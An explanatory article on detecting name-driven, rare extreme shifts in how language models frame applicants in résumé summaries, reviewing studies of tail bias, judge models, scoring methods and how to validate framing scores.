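# Monitoring language-model outputs for rare, extreme wording without group labels

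## The problem and the study that revealed it

Language models now write short descriptions of people that others act on, such as résumé summaries and reference letters. People usually check such text for unfairness by comparing group averages, for instance whether summaries of women sound less positive than summaries of men. But these averages can be almost identical even when changing only the person's name greatly alters a few descriptions. Monitoring for rare, extreme wording is an attempt to catch those few descriptions in a running system without recording anyone's race, gender or age.

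Suppose a company is hiring a chief executive. A language model receives an applicant's résumé and the job advertisement and writes a four-sentence summary that leaves out the applicant's name. The first three sentences cover the applicant's experience, and the last is about how that experience fits the job. A recruiter or a second language model then uses the summary to score the applicant from 1 to 10, and applicants above some score advance to the next round.

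*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how changing the name on a résumé can change a model's summary of it. When the résumé carried an Asian woman's name, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, ended its summary with the ability to "direct staff, collaborate with the board, and communicate effectively with stakeholders". When the same résumé carried a Black man's name, the last sentence cited "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability". Both sentences are polite and recommend the applicant, but the first lists things the applicant is able to do, while the second lists areas the applicant seems to have run. A classifier that rates how much a text presents someone as taking initiative, on a scale from 0 to 1, gave the first sentence 0.08 and the second 0.90.

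*Framing* is how an output characterises a person, for example as taking initiative or as assisting. It is distinct from the facts the output reports and from the wording of the prompt. A *framing score* is a number for one aspect of framing, such as the agency scores of 0.08 and 0.90 in the example. The *evaluative sentence* is the closing sentence, which assesses how well the person fits. A *judge* is a language model that rates another model's output, like the second model in the chief executive example. A *group label* is a record or inference of someone's race, gender, age or other protected characteristic. A *matched group* is a set of summaries whose inputs are identical except for the name. The *tail* is the small share of cases with the most extreme values of a score, or of a difference between scores. The chief executive pair is far out in the tail, since changing the name moved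 Llama's agency score by only about 0.06 on average, even between the groups most affected.

Unstable scoring also occurs in commercial products. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, an investigation of two recruitment platforms published in July 2026, found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs, under the same name, different scores from one attempt to the next.

### How the experiment worked

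Earlier work on résumé summaries had concentrated on averages. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six models summarise résumés under different names, scored the summaries for properties such as positivity and subjectivity, and tested whether the mean difference between paired summaries was zero. Changing the apparent gender almost never produced a detectable difference, but changing the apparent race did for five of the six models, in about 17% of the tests for the worst of them. A model can pass this kind of test even if names affect its summaries, because a rise in one applicant's score can cancel out an equal fall in another's.

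Nghiem and colleagues designed their experiment to examine individual cases, so only the name could vary within each one. They started from a public set of about 3,000 artificial career histories derived from anonymised real ones. They filled in each job with four tasks copied verbatim from O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations: one analytical, one managerial, one technical and one social. Every applicant had a bachelor's degree. This left 1,073 distinct résumés covering 232 job titles, most of them in five versions with different tasks from the same pool. They paired each version with three real job postings from Indeed, LinkedIn or ZipRecruiter.

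Each résumé then appeared under eight names, one for each combination of gender (male or female) and race. The first names came from a pool of 320, each closely associated with one racial group in US voter and mortgage records. The surname depended only on race: Schwartz for white candidates, Washington for Black, Vazquez for Hispanic and Yang for Asian. The summaries came from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and three models with downloadable weights: Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B.

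Each model also wrote every summary twice, with two different random seeds, at temperature zero. At that setting a model always picks the likeliest next word, so the two runs should in principle match. But small numerical differences in the software and hardware can change one word, and the rest of the sentence then follows from the new word. Comparing the two runs shows how much a summary varies when the résumé, posting, name and model stay the same. The design has 5,118 résumé versions, three postings, eight names, four models and two runs, which gives 982,656 summaries. The main analysis kept the 928,568 that had exactly four sentences and belonged to a complete set of eight names.

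The prompt told the models to write "the applicant" and "they", and not to mention the name or any sensitive attributes. The models nearly always complied. Only 0.4% of the summaries included the first name, and none included a surname or a gendered pronoun. Any effect of a name on a later reader's opinion therefore had to come through the choice of words.

On average, the names had almost no effect on the summaries, so an audit that checked only averages would have found no problem. In summaries of roughly 100 tokens (words or punctuation marks), mean length differed between groups by at most 0.71 tokens. Mean sentiment differed by at most about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The share of factual sentences describing each broad type of work, such as managerial or technical, differed by less than two percentage points.

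Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the factual sentences are largely stable and that the problem comes mainly from the evaluative sentence, but their evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. They report agency and subjectivity scores only for the evaluative sentence. Their simpler measure, word overlap between two versions, covers all four sentences. By that measure, a different name changed the third factual sentence at least as much as the evaluative one in every model. The evaluative sentence is a sensible place to start monitoring because the model gives its opinion there, but the study does not show that the other three are safe to ignore.

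### Measuring a name change against repetition

If a summary changes when the name changes, the name may be responsible, or the summary might have changed anyway. To account for this, the researchers used the variation between repeated runs as a baseline. For each model, they took all pairs of evaluative sentences that had the same résumé, posting and name but came from different runs, and computed the absolute difference in framing score within each pair. They then set a threshold, τ, at the 95th percentile of those differences, so repetition alone changes the score by more than τ in about 5% of cases.

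The next step was to keep the run fixed, swap the name, and count how often the score moved by more than the same τ. Dividing one frequency by the other gives the *across/within ratio*:

across/within ratio = (share of name swaps that move the score by more than τ) ÷ (share of repetitions that move the score by more than τ)

A ratio of 1 means large changes are as common after a name swap as after rerunning the same prompt, and a ratio of 2 means they are twice as common after the swap. The table gives the agency results for each model's most affected pair of groups.

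| Model | Threshold τ | Name swaps above τ | Across/within ratio | Mean difference between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.169 | 9.6% | 1.93 | −0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.227 | 8.8% | 1.76 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.282 | 7.5% | 1.51 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.327 | 5.3% | 1.06 | 0.000 |

The last two columns show the core finding. For Gemma, swapping an Asian man's name for a white woman's nearly doubled the frequency of large changes in agency, while the two groups' average agency scores differed by only 0.001. The ratios for subjectivity, the study's other framing score, were similar, reaching 1.98 for Gemma and 1.06 for GPT-4o-mini. Gemma's subjectivity ratio calls for some caution because about 95% of its repetitions did not change that score at all. The threshold for a large change is only 0.042, so fairly small changes count as large.

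GPT-4o-mini's wording was the least steady of the four models, but its ratio doesn't show this because it measures only what the name adds to the noise. Repetition alone moved the model's agency score by 0.079 on average, against 0.025 for Gemma, and its threshold is almost twice as high as Gemma's. A name swap moved the score by about 0.081, hardly more than repetition did. An applicant's summary from GPT-4o-mini therefore still depends a good deal on chance, though little on the applicant's name.

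The results do not depend on setting the cutoff at the 95th percentile. When Nghiem and colleagues varied the cutoff from the 90th to the 99th percentile, the ratios for the three open models held steady or rose, so the effect of the name is concentrated in the largest changes. The risk of landing in the tail also varied with two features that involve no group label. It was higher for applicants with more jobs on their résumé and generally lower when the résumé matched the posting more closely.

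The experiment has no control that swaps a name for another from the same group, such as one white man's name for another. Its baseline repeats the same name, so the ratio measures the effect of changing the name at all, and we can't tell whether changing the group adds to it. The researchers found that swaps within a race were less likely to produce tail cases than swaps across races, and they read this as a sign that the demographic contrast drives the effect. But swaps across races also changed the surname, which swaps within a race kept, so they altered more of the input. Seshadri and colleagues ran the missing comparison on a related task, ranking résumés against a job advertisement. They found that changes with no demographic content, such as typing errors, sometimes disturbed the rankings about as much as changes of group did. Some of the apparent sensitivity to race or gender in the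 summaries may therefore be sensitivity to any change in the text.

### From wording to hiring scores

A shift in a classifier's score matters to an applicant only if it changes what the next reader decides. To test whether it does, Nghiem and colleagues simulated the second half of the hiring process. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, rated applicants from 1 to 10 on competence, agency and overall fit for the job. Each judge read the original résumé with the name on it in one condition, the evaluative sentence alone in another, and the full four-sentence summary in a third. Each condition covered 5,000 matched groups of eight, or 40,000 texts.

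When the judges read the résumé, they consistently favoured some groups. The GPT judge gave Black and Hispanic women an average fit score of 5.66 and white men 5.50, with Asian men close to the bottom at 5.52. The differences are statistically clear but very small, with group membership accounting for about 0.1% of the variation in scores.

When the same judge read only the evaluative sentence, the gap between the highest and lowest group average shrank from 0.17 to 0.04. Without the name, the judge could react only to the name's effect on the wording. Under the GPT judge, there were almost no significant group differences. The paper's main text reports none, which is correct for the summaries GPT-4o-mini wrote. For the summaries Gemma wrote, the appendix marks small differences in competence and agency as significant, with effect sizes of 0.0003 or less.

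Results were worse for individual applicants. The table shows the results within matched groups, where all eight versions describe the same person and should get the same score. Gemma generated the summaries. The flip rate is the share of name pairs in which one version scores at least 6 for fit and the other does not.

| Judge | What the judge read | Groups with any gap in fit score | Groups with a gap of 2 or more points | Flip rate |
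|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 47.4% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Evaluative sentence only | 57.1% | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 40.2% | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 27.2% | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Evaluative sentence only | 43.6% | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 32.2% | 8.3% | 4.4% |

The flip rate is the share of pairs of versions that fall on opposite sides of the pass mark. Eight versions make 28 pairs, and if *k* of the eight pass, *k* × (8 − *k*) pairs are split. The flip rate is therefore 25% (7 of 28) if one version fails and seven pass, and 57% (16 of 28) if four pass and four fail. The figures in the table are averages over all groups, most of which had no split.

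When each judge scored the evaluative sentence alone, large score gaps became about two and a half times as common. When two versions of the same evaluative sentence differed more in agency, their fit scores also tended to differ more. Differences in agency and subjectivity together explained 9% of the variation in score gaps for the GPT judge and 17% for the Gemma judge. A monitor that relies on these two framing scores will therefore miss most of the disagreement.

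Few companies would show a recruiter only one of the summary's four sentences, so the rows for the full summary are more realistic. Across all groups, large gaps under the GPT judge were about as common with the full summary (5.9%) as with the résumé (5.4%). But among the tenth of groups whose evaluative sentences varied most in agency, 15.2% had a gap of two points or more when the judge read the full summary, compared with 7.2% when it read the résumé and 33.9% when it read the evaluative sentence alone. Nghiem and colleagues call this anchoring, meaning that the evaluative sentence creates an impression that the three factual sentences only partly correct.

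Anchoring is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it because the factual sentences also varied from name to name. A cleaner test would keep them fixed and change only the evaluative sentence. The judge received only the summary in this condition, although the paper sometimes describes the result as framing that overrides the facts even when the full résumé is available. The effect also depends heavily on which model wrote the text. For summaries by GPT-4o-mini, the corresponding figure in the most variable tenth was 7.8%, compared with 5.7% for the résumé.

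A larger gap in the simulation is that none of its three conditions was a repetition baseline, in which the judges would score eight summaries that a model had written under the same name. Some of the 14.0% would surely remain in such a test, because the wording also changes between repeated runs, but the study does not show how much.

### Directional bias and symmetric instability

*Directional bias* is a difference that consistently favours one group over another, as when the GPT judge read résumés and gave Black and Hispanic women slightly higher scores than white men. *Symmetric instability* means that results change with the name but favour no group consistently. An audit that compares average scores can miss this instability, as Gemma's agency scores show. When the researchers swapped an Asian man's name for a white woman's, 4.6% of cases moved beyond the threshold in one direction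 and 5.0% moved beyond it in the other. These changes nearly cancel in the average, even though each of these applicants got a noticeably different description.

Among the groups with the most variable evaluative sentences, too, no race-gender group scored highest or lowest more often than expected by chance. But some groups were more exposed to large swings in both directions, and the highest ratios mostly involved Hispanic and Asian names.

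Whether symmetric instability counts as discrimination is debatable. Nghiem and colleagues say it violates *counterfactual fairness*, a standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. It requires that a decision about a person stay the same if only their protected characteristic were different. Nghiem and colleagues also draw on the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argued in 2022 that arbitrary decisions can wrong people even when they don't affect one group more than others, especially when one system makes them across a whole market. An applicant who loses an interview because of a chance phrase has grounds for complaint under either argument.

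For GPT-4o-mini, this is mostly plain unreliability that would exist even if everyone had the same name, since changing the name added almost no variation beyond that from rerunning the model. For Gemma, the name clearly added something. The distinction matters little to an applicant, who loses the interview either way. It matters more to a lawyer, who has to show a disadvantage tied to a group, and most for monitoring. An operator can look for signs of unreliability without knowing anyone's group, such as text that changes when the model runs again or that two readers disagree about. A steady preference for one group produces no such signs. A model that always describes women as slightly less decisive, in the same words every time, could look stable in each case. Signals that use no group label can therefore help with symmetric instability but do little against directional bias, which still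 requires comparing groups.

### Limits and evidence from newer models

All four models in the experiment date from 2024, and three of them are small by current standards. Seshadri and colleagues found some indication that smaller models change their summaries more when the name changes, so the ratios of 1.5 to 1.9 may not hold for the models that companies buy in late 2026.

The résumés were artificial, with four lines of standard task description per job. Nghiem and colleagues expect this to make their figures a lower bound, because real résumés contain more cues to a person's background. They may be right, but in their own analysis longer résumés mostly had a lower risk of landing in the tail, and real résumés usually contain more information than a list of tasks. The names and job postings were American, with a single surname for each race. Two runs per summary are enough to estimate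 how much scores vary between runs across a large collection, but they give little evidence of how stable any one case is.

No human recruiters took part in the study, but people do not reliably filter out a model's errors. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) cites a résumé-screening experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which a language model's biased recommendations changed the decisions of the people reviewing them. However, a recommendation is much more explicit than a choice of words, and it remains unknown whether a recruiter would react to "staff management" as the judges did.

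Nobody appears to have repeated the summary experiment on newer models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It tested fourteen models, released between 2023 and April 2026, on the yes-or-no question of whether an applicant should get a phone screen. The study gave each model 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for a typically white or typically Black name. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, shows the symmetric pattern clearly. Its answer was yes for only the white name in 871 pairs and for only the Black name in 904. Its callback rates for the two groups differ by 0.14 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, yet the answer changed with the name in 7.4% of pairs.

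That study has no repetition baseline either. Gao and colleagues assume that answers at temperature zero don't change between runs. The two-run comparison in *Bias in the Tails* casts doubt on that assumption, though a one-word answer has less room to vary than a paragraph. Some of the 7.4% may therefore be noise unrelated to names.

Some other recent models still favor one group over another. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model from April 2026, answered yes for only the Black name in 895 pairs and for only the white name in 511. In hiring tests set in Japan, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored female names higher than identically qualified men. The difference was statistically significant for all but Llama 3.3 70B. Roy and colleagues, by contrast, found little or no name bias in the four models they tested.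 These mixed results don't justify assuming that directional bias has disappeared and only instability remains.

The direction can also depend on what the model has to produce. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries and write short recommendations for matched résumés. Every model gave the male version a higher average salary, by 1% to 3%. The difference came partly from the name, title and pronouns and partly from gendered adjectives in the profile. In the recommendations, changing the name, title and pronouns alone had a detectable effect on warm or agentic wording in only one of sixteen comparisons, which agrees with the near-zero averages in the summary experiment. Keita and colleagues did not look at the extremes, so extreme framing in current models remains unmeasured.

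### The original proposal and what remains untested

In an appendix to *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem and colleagues use their findings to advise organisations that run such systems. They recommend tracking factual accuracy and evaluative framing separately. They also suggest extracting the facts in one step and writing the evaluative sentence in another, with constraints on style in the second step. Their third suggestion, which they call tail-aware triage, is the one that concerns monitoring. *Triage* means choosing which outputs get scarce attention, such as human review or a second attempt by the model.

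The scheme has two parts. In the live system, where the operator may not know anyone's race or gender, it flags risky outputs using *group-agnostic signals*, which are warning signs that need no group label. The paper's examples are "extreme S4 framing scores or high judge disagreement", where S4 is the evaluative sentence. Outputs beyond a preset threshold go to a human. A separate *offline group audit* uses data with group labels or group-coded names to check whether large swings have become less frequent for the groups they affected.

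The paper did not test either of those two examples as a flag. The tail in its experiment consists of large differences between versions of a summary, rather than extreme framing scores. Measuring such a difference requires at least two versions, but a live system has only one, with one score. An evaluative sentence might score 0.95 for agency under all eight names, which is extreme but stable. Another might score 0.35 under one name and 0.60 under the next. Neither score is extreme, but the difference exceeds Gemma's threshold. Extreme scores may well be more common among unstable cases, but the paper contains no figures on that.

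Judge disagreement is untested for a different reason. The simulation used two judges, but the "disagreement" column in its tables reports the spread of scores that one judge gave to the eight versions of a summary. Nghiem and colleagues never compared the two judges' ratings of the same text or tested whether texts on which judges differ are the ones that change with the name.

They tested a form of repetition. In 72% to 88% of the matched groups where a name swap produced a large change in framing, running the model again under the same name also produced a large change, so they recommend repeated generation as an easy first check. They did not try it in a working queue or intervene on any flagged summary to see whether the tail got smaller.

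## Scoring how an output describes a person

A monitor that flags extreme framing depends on the quality of its scores, which can come from a word list, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a judge that follows a written rubric. These methods respond to different features of a sentence, so the choice of method largely determines which summaries a person will review. Nghiem and colleagues used a word list to score subjectivity and a classifier to score agency. For individual pairs of sentences, the changes in the two scores correlated at only 0.29 to 0.40, depending on the model. The scores shouldn't match exactly, because subjectivity and agency are different properties, but a review queue based on one would contain quite different summaries from a queue based on the other.

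### Word lists

The subjectivity score comes from TextBlob, a free Python library whose dictionary gives each entry a subjectivity value between 0 and 1. TextBlob averages the values of the words in a text, skipping those that have no entry. A text with no listed words scores 0. The method is fast and repeatable, and an operator can see which words produced a score.

Its weakness is that a single sentence contains few listed words, so one of them can determine the score. Llama wrote two almost identical evaluative sentences for a senior electrical engineering job. One ended with the applicant's ability to manage and support production processes, and scored 0. The other added "which are key responsibilities of the role" and scored 1. Nghiem and colleagues attribute such jumps to small cues like "key duties", a routine phrase in job advertisements that doesn't describe the applicant. A sentence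 about a court reporter scored 0 even though it contained the actual judgement, "aligns well".

Word lists work better on longer texts, because the score is averaged over many words. In a one-sentence verdict, an extreme score may come from a single unusual word.

### Trained classifiers

The agency score comes from the Language Agency Classifier, which Yixin Wan and colleagues released. The classifier is a neural network trained on sentences that people had labelled as agentic (active, decisive, initiating) or not (passive, reactive). It outputs the probability that a sentence is agentic. Because it processes the whole sentence, this probability can depend on who did what as well as on single words.

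A probability of this kind is not an amount of agency. A two-class network typically computes an internal score *z* and converts it with the formula

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Raising *z* from 0 to 1 lifts the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 3 to 4 lifts it only from 0.95 to 0.98. A small rewording can therefore change a borderline sentence's score a lot. The score measures the classifier's confidence, so a score of 0.90 doesn't mean that a sentence is eleven times as agentic as one that scores 0.08.

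Nghiem and colleagues explain the gap between the two scores in the chief executive example as a shift from describing capacity to describing ownership. This explanation fits the shortened quotation in their main text better than the full sentences in their appendix. The full low-scoring sentence lists abilities that the job requires and only implies that the applicant has them. The high-scoring sentence says the applicant's experience fits "particularly in terms of" the areas it lists. A recruiter could reasonably find "direct staff" more forceful than "staff management".

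The words "collaborate" and "communicate" may have lowered the first score, since the low-scoring sentences in the paper's GPT-4o-mini and Qwen examples also stress communication or cooperation. But these words can't be the whole explanation. In the Gemma example, a sentence that listed "student mentorship, curriculum development, research, and collaboration" scored 0.92 and one that listed "teaching, advising, and research" scored 0.04, though few readers would think the two differ that much.

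Nobody has asked human readers about these pairs, but the judges in the hiring simulation provide indirect evidence. Nghiem and colleagues fitted a line relating differences in framing to differences in fit scores, using evaluative sentences written by Gemma. If the line also holds for Llama's sentences, an agency gap of 0.82 corresponds to an expected fit gap of about 1.4 points out of 10 under the GPT judge and 2.2 under the Gemma judge. The expected fit gap between two sentences with the same framing scores is about 0.2. Large gaps in the classifier's score therefore go with larger differences in fit scores on average, at least when other models are the judges. The line predicts the fit gap for any single pair poorly, because framing explains little of the variation in fit.

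The classifier may also perform worse on résumé summaries than on the text it was trained on. When Nghiem and colleagues tested another of their instruments, which sorts sentences by type of work, on 48 sentences they wrote themselves, its accuracy fell from 85% to 71%. They report no such test for the agency classifier. Flagging every sentence that scores below 0.10 would have caught the chief executive summary, but also the harmless sentence about teaching and advising. The raw score can therefore be a reason to look at a summary, but not proof that something is wrong with it.

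### Judges with a rubric

A judge receives the text and instructions that define the property and the scale, and usually returns a whole number. The operator can ask for exactly the property that matters, which neither TextBlob nor a ready-made classifier allows. The definition needs care, though. The judges in the hiring simulation also scored "agency", but their rubric defined it as the applicant's potential for initiative, leadership and independent results. Their score is a prediction about a person, while the classifier's agency score describes the wording of a sentence.

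*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) models how a whole-number rating arises. Each text has an underlying quality θ. The judge forms an impression of it with some random error, and a series of cut points β turns that impression into a score. In the standard form of this model, the chance that a text scores at least *k* is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k)))

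where α is larger for a more consistent judge. Two nearly identical texts can get different scores if a cut point lies between them, and two clearly different texts can tie if none does. A one-point difference on its own is therefore weak evidence.

Judges also differ widely in how harshly they score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared several with human marks on exam essays scored from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. Deducting 100 points from every essay wouldn't change a judge's correlation with the human marks, so correlation can't detect this kind of offset.

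The judges also scored the weakest and strongest essays too close to the middle. They scored the weakest fifth 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low, although the paper treats these figures as upper bounds. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites earlier work on text evaluation that found the same avoidance of extreme ratings. A rule like "flag every 1 or 2 out of 10" may therefore flag almost nothing. Flagging each judge's lowest-ranked outputs, whatever their absolute scores, is safer.

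A judge may also respond to the wrong feature. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with text length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. A judge's severity can vary between rubric items too. *Rating the Raters* (2026) tested nine models on ten items about hate speech and found that, in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and item, the model was significantly more severe or more lenient than expected.

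The numbers on a rating scale can affect how models score a text. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), models put substantially more texts in the high-toxicity category when the scale included negative numbers, apparently because they treated 0 as "not toxic". The paper recommends that the lowest number on such scales mean the property is absent, and that the analysis be repeated with at least one other scale.

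### What counts as extreme

No fixed value on a scale from 0 to 1 is extreme for every model. The table shows how much the subjectivity score changed when each model summarised the same résumé twice under the same name. The last column divides the average change over all repetitions by the share of repetitions in which the score changed, which gives the average change among those repetitions.

| Model | Repetitions with no change | Threshold τ (95th percentile) | 99th percentile | Average change when the score moved |
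|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8% | 0.042 | 0.633 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 0.350 | 0.733 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 76.2% | 0.333 | 0.700 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6% | 0.600 | 0.817 | 0.30 |

Gemma's threshold is about a fourteenth of GPT-4o-mini's because only 5.2% of Gemma's repetitions changed the score. When Gemma's score did change, it moved by a third of the scale on average, slightly more than GPT-4o-mini's did. The 95th percentile falls just inside that 5.2%, so the threshold equals one of the smallest changes, and at the 94th percentile it would be zero. For Gemma, "beyond the threshold" therefore means little more than "different".

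The agency score varies more smoothly and is less fragile in this respect. For Gemma, its threshold is 0.169 at the 95th percentile and 0.424 at the 99th.

These are distributions of changes between runs. Nghiem and colleagues don't publish the distribution of the scores themselves, which an operator would need to decide whether a single summary is extreme. Operators have to collect that distribution from their own outputs, separately for each model and prompt. Where they set the cut-off in the tail then depends mainly on how many outputs people can review.

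### Floors, ceilings and ties

Many scores cluster at the ends of the scale. If 12% of summaries score exactly 1 for subjectivity, no cut-off can select the top 5%. The operator must flag all of those summaries, flag none of them, or choose among them another way.

Later calculation can't recover the missing order. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulated a test that became too easy for its candidates. As the share of perfect scores rose from 0.2% to about 25%, the number of distinct ability estimates among the top fifth fell from 369 to 43. No statistical model can distinguish candidates whose answers are identical. The remedy is a more detailed measure, such as a rubric with several separate questions.

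The end of a scale can also create apparent bias. Suppose that changing the name shifts a judge's impression up by one point for half of all applicants and down by one point for the other half. Applicants who start at 5 out of 10 move to 6 or 4, and their average stays at 5. Applicants who start at 10 can't rise, so half stay at 10, half drop to 9, and their average falls to 9.5. If one group's summaries tend to score near the top, an audit of averages will show a penalty against that group, even though the name change was as likely to raise the judge's impression as to lower it.

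If a judge avoids extreme ratings, the highest score it gives in practice may be well below 10. In the hiring simulation, the GPT judge rated fit at about 5.6 on average when it read résumés and 7.8 when it read GPT-4o-mini's full summaries, so scores for the summaries had much less room to rise.

Floors cause a similar problem. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether chatbots reinforce one-sided attachments, rescored its responses with a second judge that rarely gave a 0. The average control score rose from 0.29 to 1.21. Both judges ranked the tested models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.98. But in one set of treatment-control comparisons, 22 of 24 results were significant under the first judge and only 12 under the second. For the two Claude models, which had the lowest control scores under the first judge, the estimated effects became negative.

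The scale does not cause every odd result. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested whether a five-point ceiling explained why judges' ratings had shifted downwards. Away from the ceiling, 50 of 60 effects were still negative, with an average of −0.23. Repeating an analysis without the scores near either end of the scale is an easy way to check whether its limits explain a result.

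Researchers who must keep those scores can use Tobit regression, which treats a score at the limit as "at least this high". In the second of two experiments in *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of attitudes to policy risks, the treatment pushed more participants to the top of the scale, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones. However, Tobit corrects an average effect, so an operator can't use it to identify which of two tied summaries is worse.

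### Extreme scores and extreme differences

A live system can measure a score but not how far it would move under another name. On a bounded scale, the two are partly linked. If two scores between 0 and 1 differ by *d*, the lower one is at most 1 − *d* and the higher one is at least *d*. The chief executive gap of 0.82 therefore required one score of at most 0.18 and another of at least 0.82. Monitoring both ends of the scale will catch every summary involved in a gap that large, along with many ordinary ones.

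This link doesn't help with gaps of up to 0.5, because the two scores can lie on either side of the middle. Most large changes in the résumé experiment were probably no larger than 0.5. For Gemma's most affected pair of groups, 9.6% of name swaps moved the agency score by more than 0.169, but only 5% moved it by more than 0.278. So nearly half of the large changes were smaller than 0.28.

Two invented cases show how a level can be a good or a bad guide. Suppose a chief executive's summary scores 0.08 under the applicant's real name and would score between 0.80 and 0.92 under seven other names. A cut-off of 0.10 correctly flags it, because the description depends heavily on the name. Now suppose a receptionist's summary mentions greeting visitors and passing on messages, and scores 0.07 under all eight names. The same cut-off flags this summary too, although its score is low because of the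 job and doesn't change with the name.

Comparing each summary with similar ones removes much of this second kind of error. The operator checks what share of summaries for the same job family, from the same model and prompt, score lower, rather than whether the score is below 0.10. About a third of other receptionists' summaries might score below the receptionist's 0.07, while less than 1% of managers' summaries score below the chief executive's 0.08. Nghiem and colleagues found that instability also varied by job family, and that the most affected families largely involved interpersonal judgement, leadership or decision-making.

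A fair comparison would also match sentence pattern. The low-scoring chief executive sentence lists what the job requires, so it would be compared with other sentences that list job requirements. If they all score around 0.10, the low score comes from the construction.

Comparing summaries only within a job family makes the cut-off very uncertain when the family is small. With 40 summaries, the lowest 5% consists of only two. A monitor could pool small job families, as Nghiem and colleagues did in one analysis for those with fewer than 30 cases. A more serious problem is that wording that is usual in a job family counts as normal. If a model describes all secretaries as merely supporting other people's work, no secretary's summary will stand out. Since many occupations employ mostly women or mostly men, this can hide a group difference that only an offline audit would find.

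### Checking a framing judge against people

The most detailed check of a framing judge comes from research outside hiring. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested whether models slant true information when an institution gives them a goal. Each of 160 scenarios contained three facts in favour of a decision and three against it. A model summarised them once neutrally and once on behalf of someone such as a health-insurance enrolment specialist. The summaries kept most of the facts but changed the wording. In one example, an annual maximum of $8,900 in costs became "just $8,900".

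A judge model, Qwen3 8B, scored this framing given the original fact, whether that fact was favourable, the institution's goal and the model's sentence. The score was +1 if the wording helped the goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it hurt the goal. This design would transfer well to résumés. A judge given the original résumé line can assess whether the summary strengthens, weakens or repeats it, and so can distinguish a summary that belittles a receptionist's duties from one that just reports them.

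Giannouris and colleagues then labelled 100 sentences by hand, about a third from each of the judge's three categories.

| Human label | Judge: −1 | Judge: 0 | Judge: +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (hurts the goal) | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| 0 (neutral) | 2 | 24 | 6 |
| +1 (helps the goal) | 1 | 2 | 25 |

The judge matched the human label in 79 cases. About 33 matches would have occurred by chance, given how often each side used each label. Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that the judge achieved, is therefore (0.79 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or about 0.69. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, warn that people usually validate judges by exact agreement alone, which overstates how well judges tell cases apart. This warning is especially relevant to rare events. If 95% of sentences are neutral, a judge that always answers "neutral" agrees with people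 95% of the time but has a kappa of zero.

In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the judge gave the more favourable label. People agreed with 25 of its 33 +1 labels, or 76%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 59% to 87%. The judge also missed 10 of the 40 sentences that people considered unfavourable. A hiring monitor that leaned the same way would miss some of the wording that diminishes an applicant, which is arguably the more serious mistake.

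To find out whether the Qwen judge treated Qwen's own text differently, Giannouris and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B rescore 5,129 sentence–fact pairs. The measured framing effect kept the same direction but rose from 0.185 to 0.294 (59%) for text by Qwen3 8B and from 0.234 to 0.315 (35%) for text by Llama 3.1 8B. The two increases differed by 0.029, with a 95% interval from −0.039 to 0.096, so the test found no favouritism but couldn't rule out a moderate amount. The increases themselves matter more to an operator, because a threshold set with one judge won't carry over to its replacement.

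The researchers also tested whether the final score reflects anything readers notice, since agreement on labels doesn't show this. Two people compared the neutral and goal-driven outputs for the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring pairs, without knowing which output was which. They picked the goal-driven output as creating an unduly favourable impression in 56% of judgements on high-scoring pairs and 14% on low-scoring pairs. The score thus separates the two ends fairly well, although readers didn't pick the goal-driven output in 44% of judgements on the highest-scoring pairs. No equivalent test exists for agency or subjectivity in résumé summaries.

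### Validating a score before using it

An operator can run a basic validation in a few days with its own outputs:

1. Write down the property in one sentence, with examples of high, middling and low wording. Decide whether it concerns the text alone or the text compared with the résumé.
2. Test the score on known cases. Take 30 or so summaries and write a stronger and a weaker version of each with the same facts. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) did something similar with answers whose correctness it knew, and its judges gave right answers 3.91 out of 5 on average and wrong ones 2.32. Also make edits that shouldn't matter, such as removing "key", and check that the score stays put.
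3. Plot the scores of at least several hundred real outputs for each model and prompt. Look for values shared by many outputs, and check that a small move in the cut-off doesn't multiply the number of flags.
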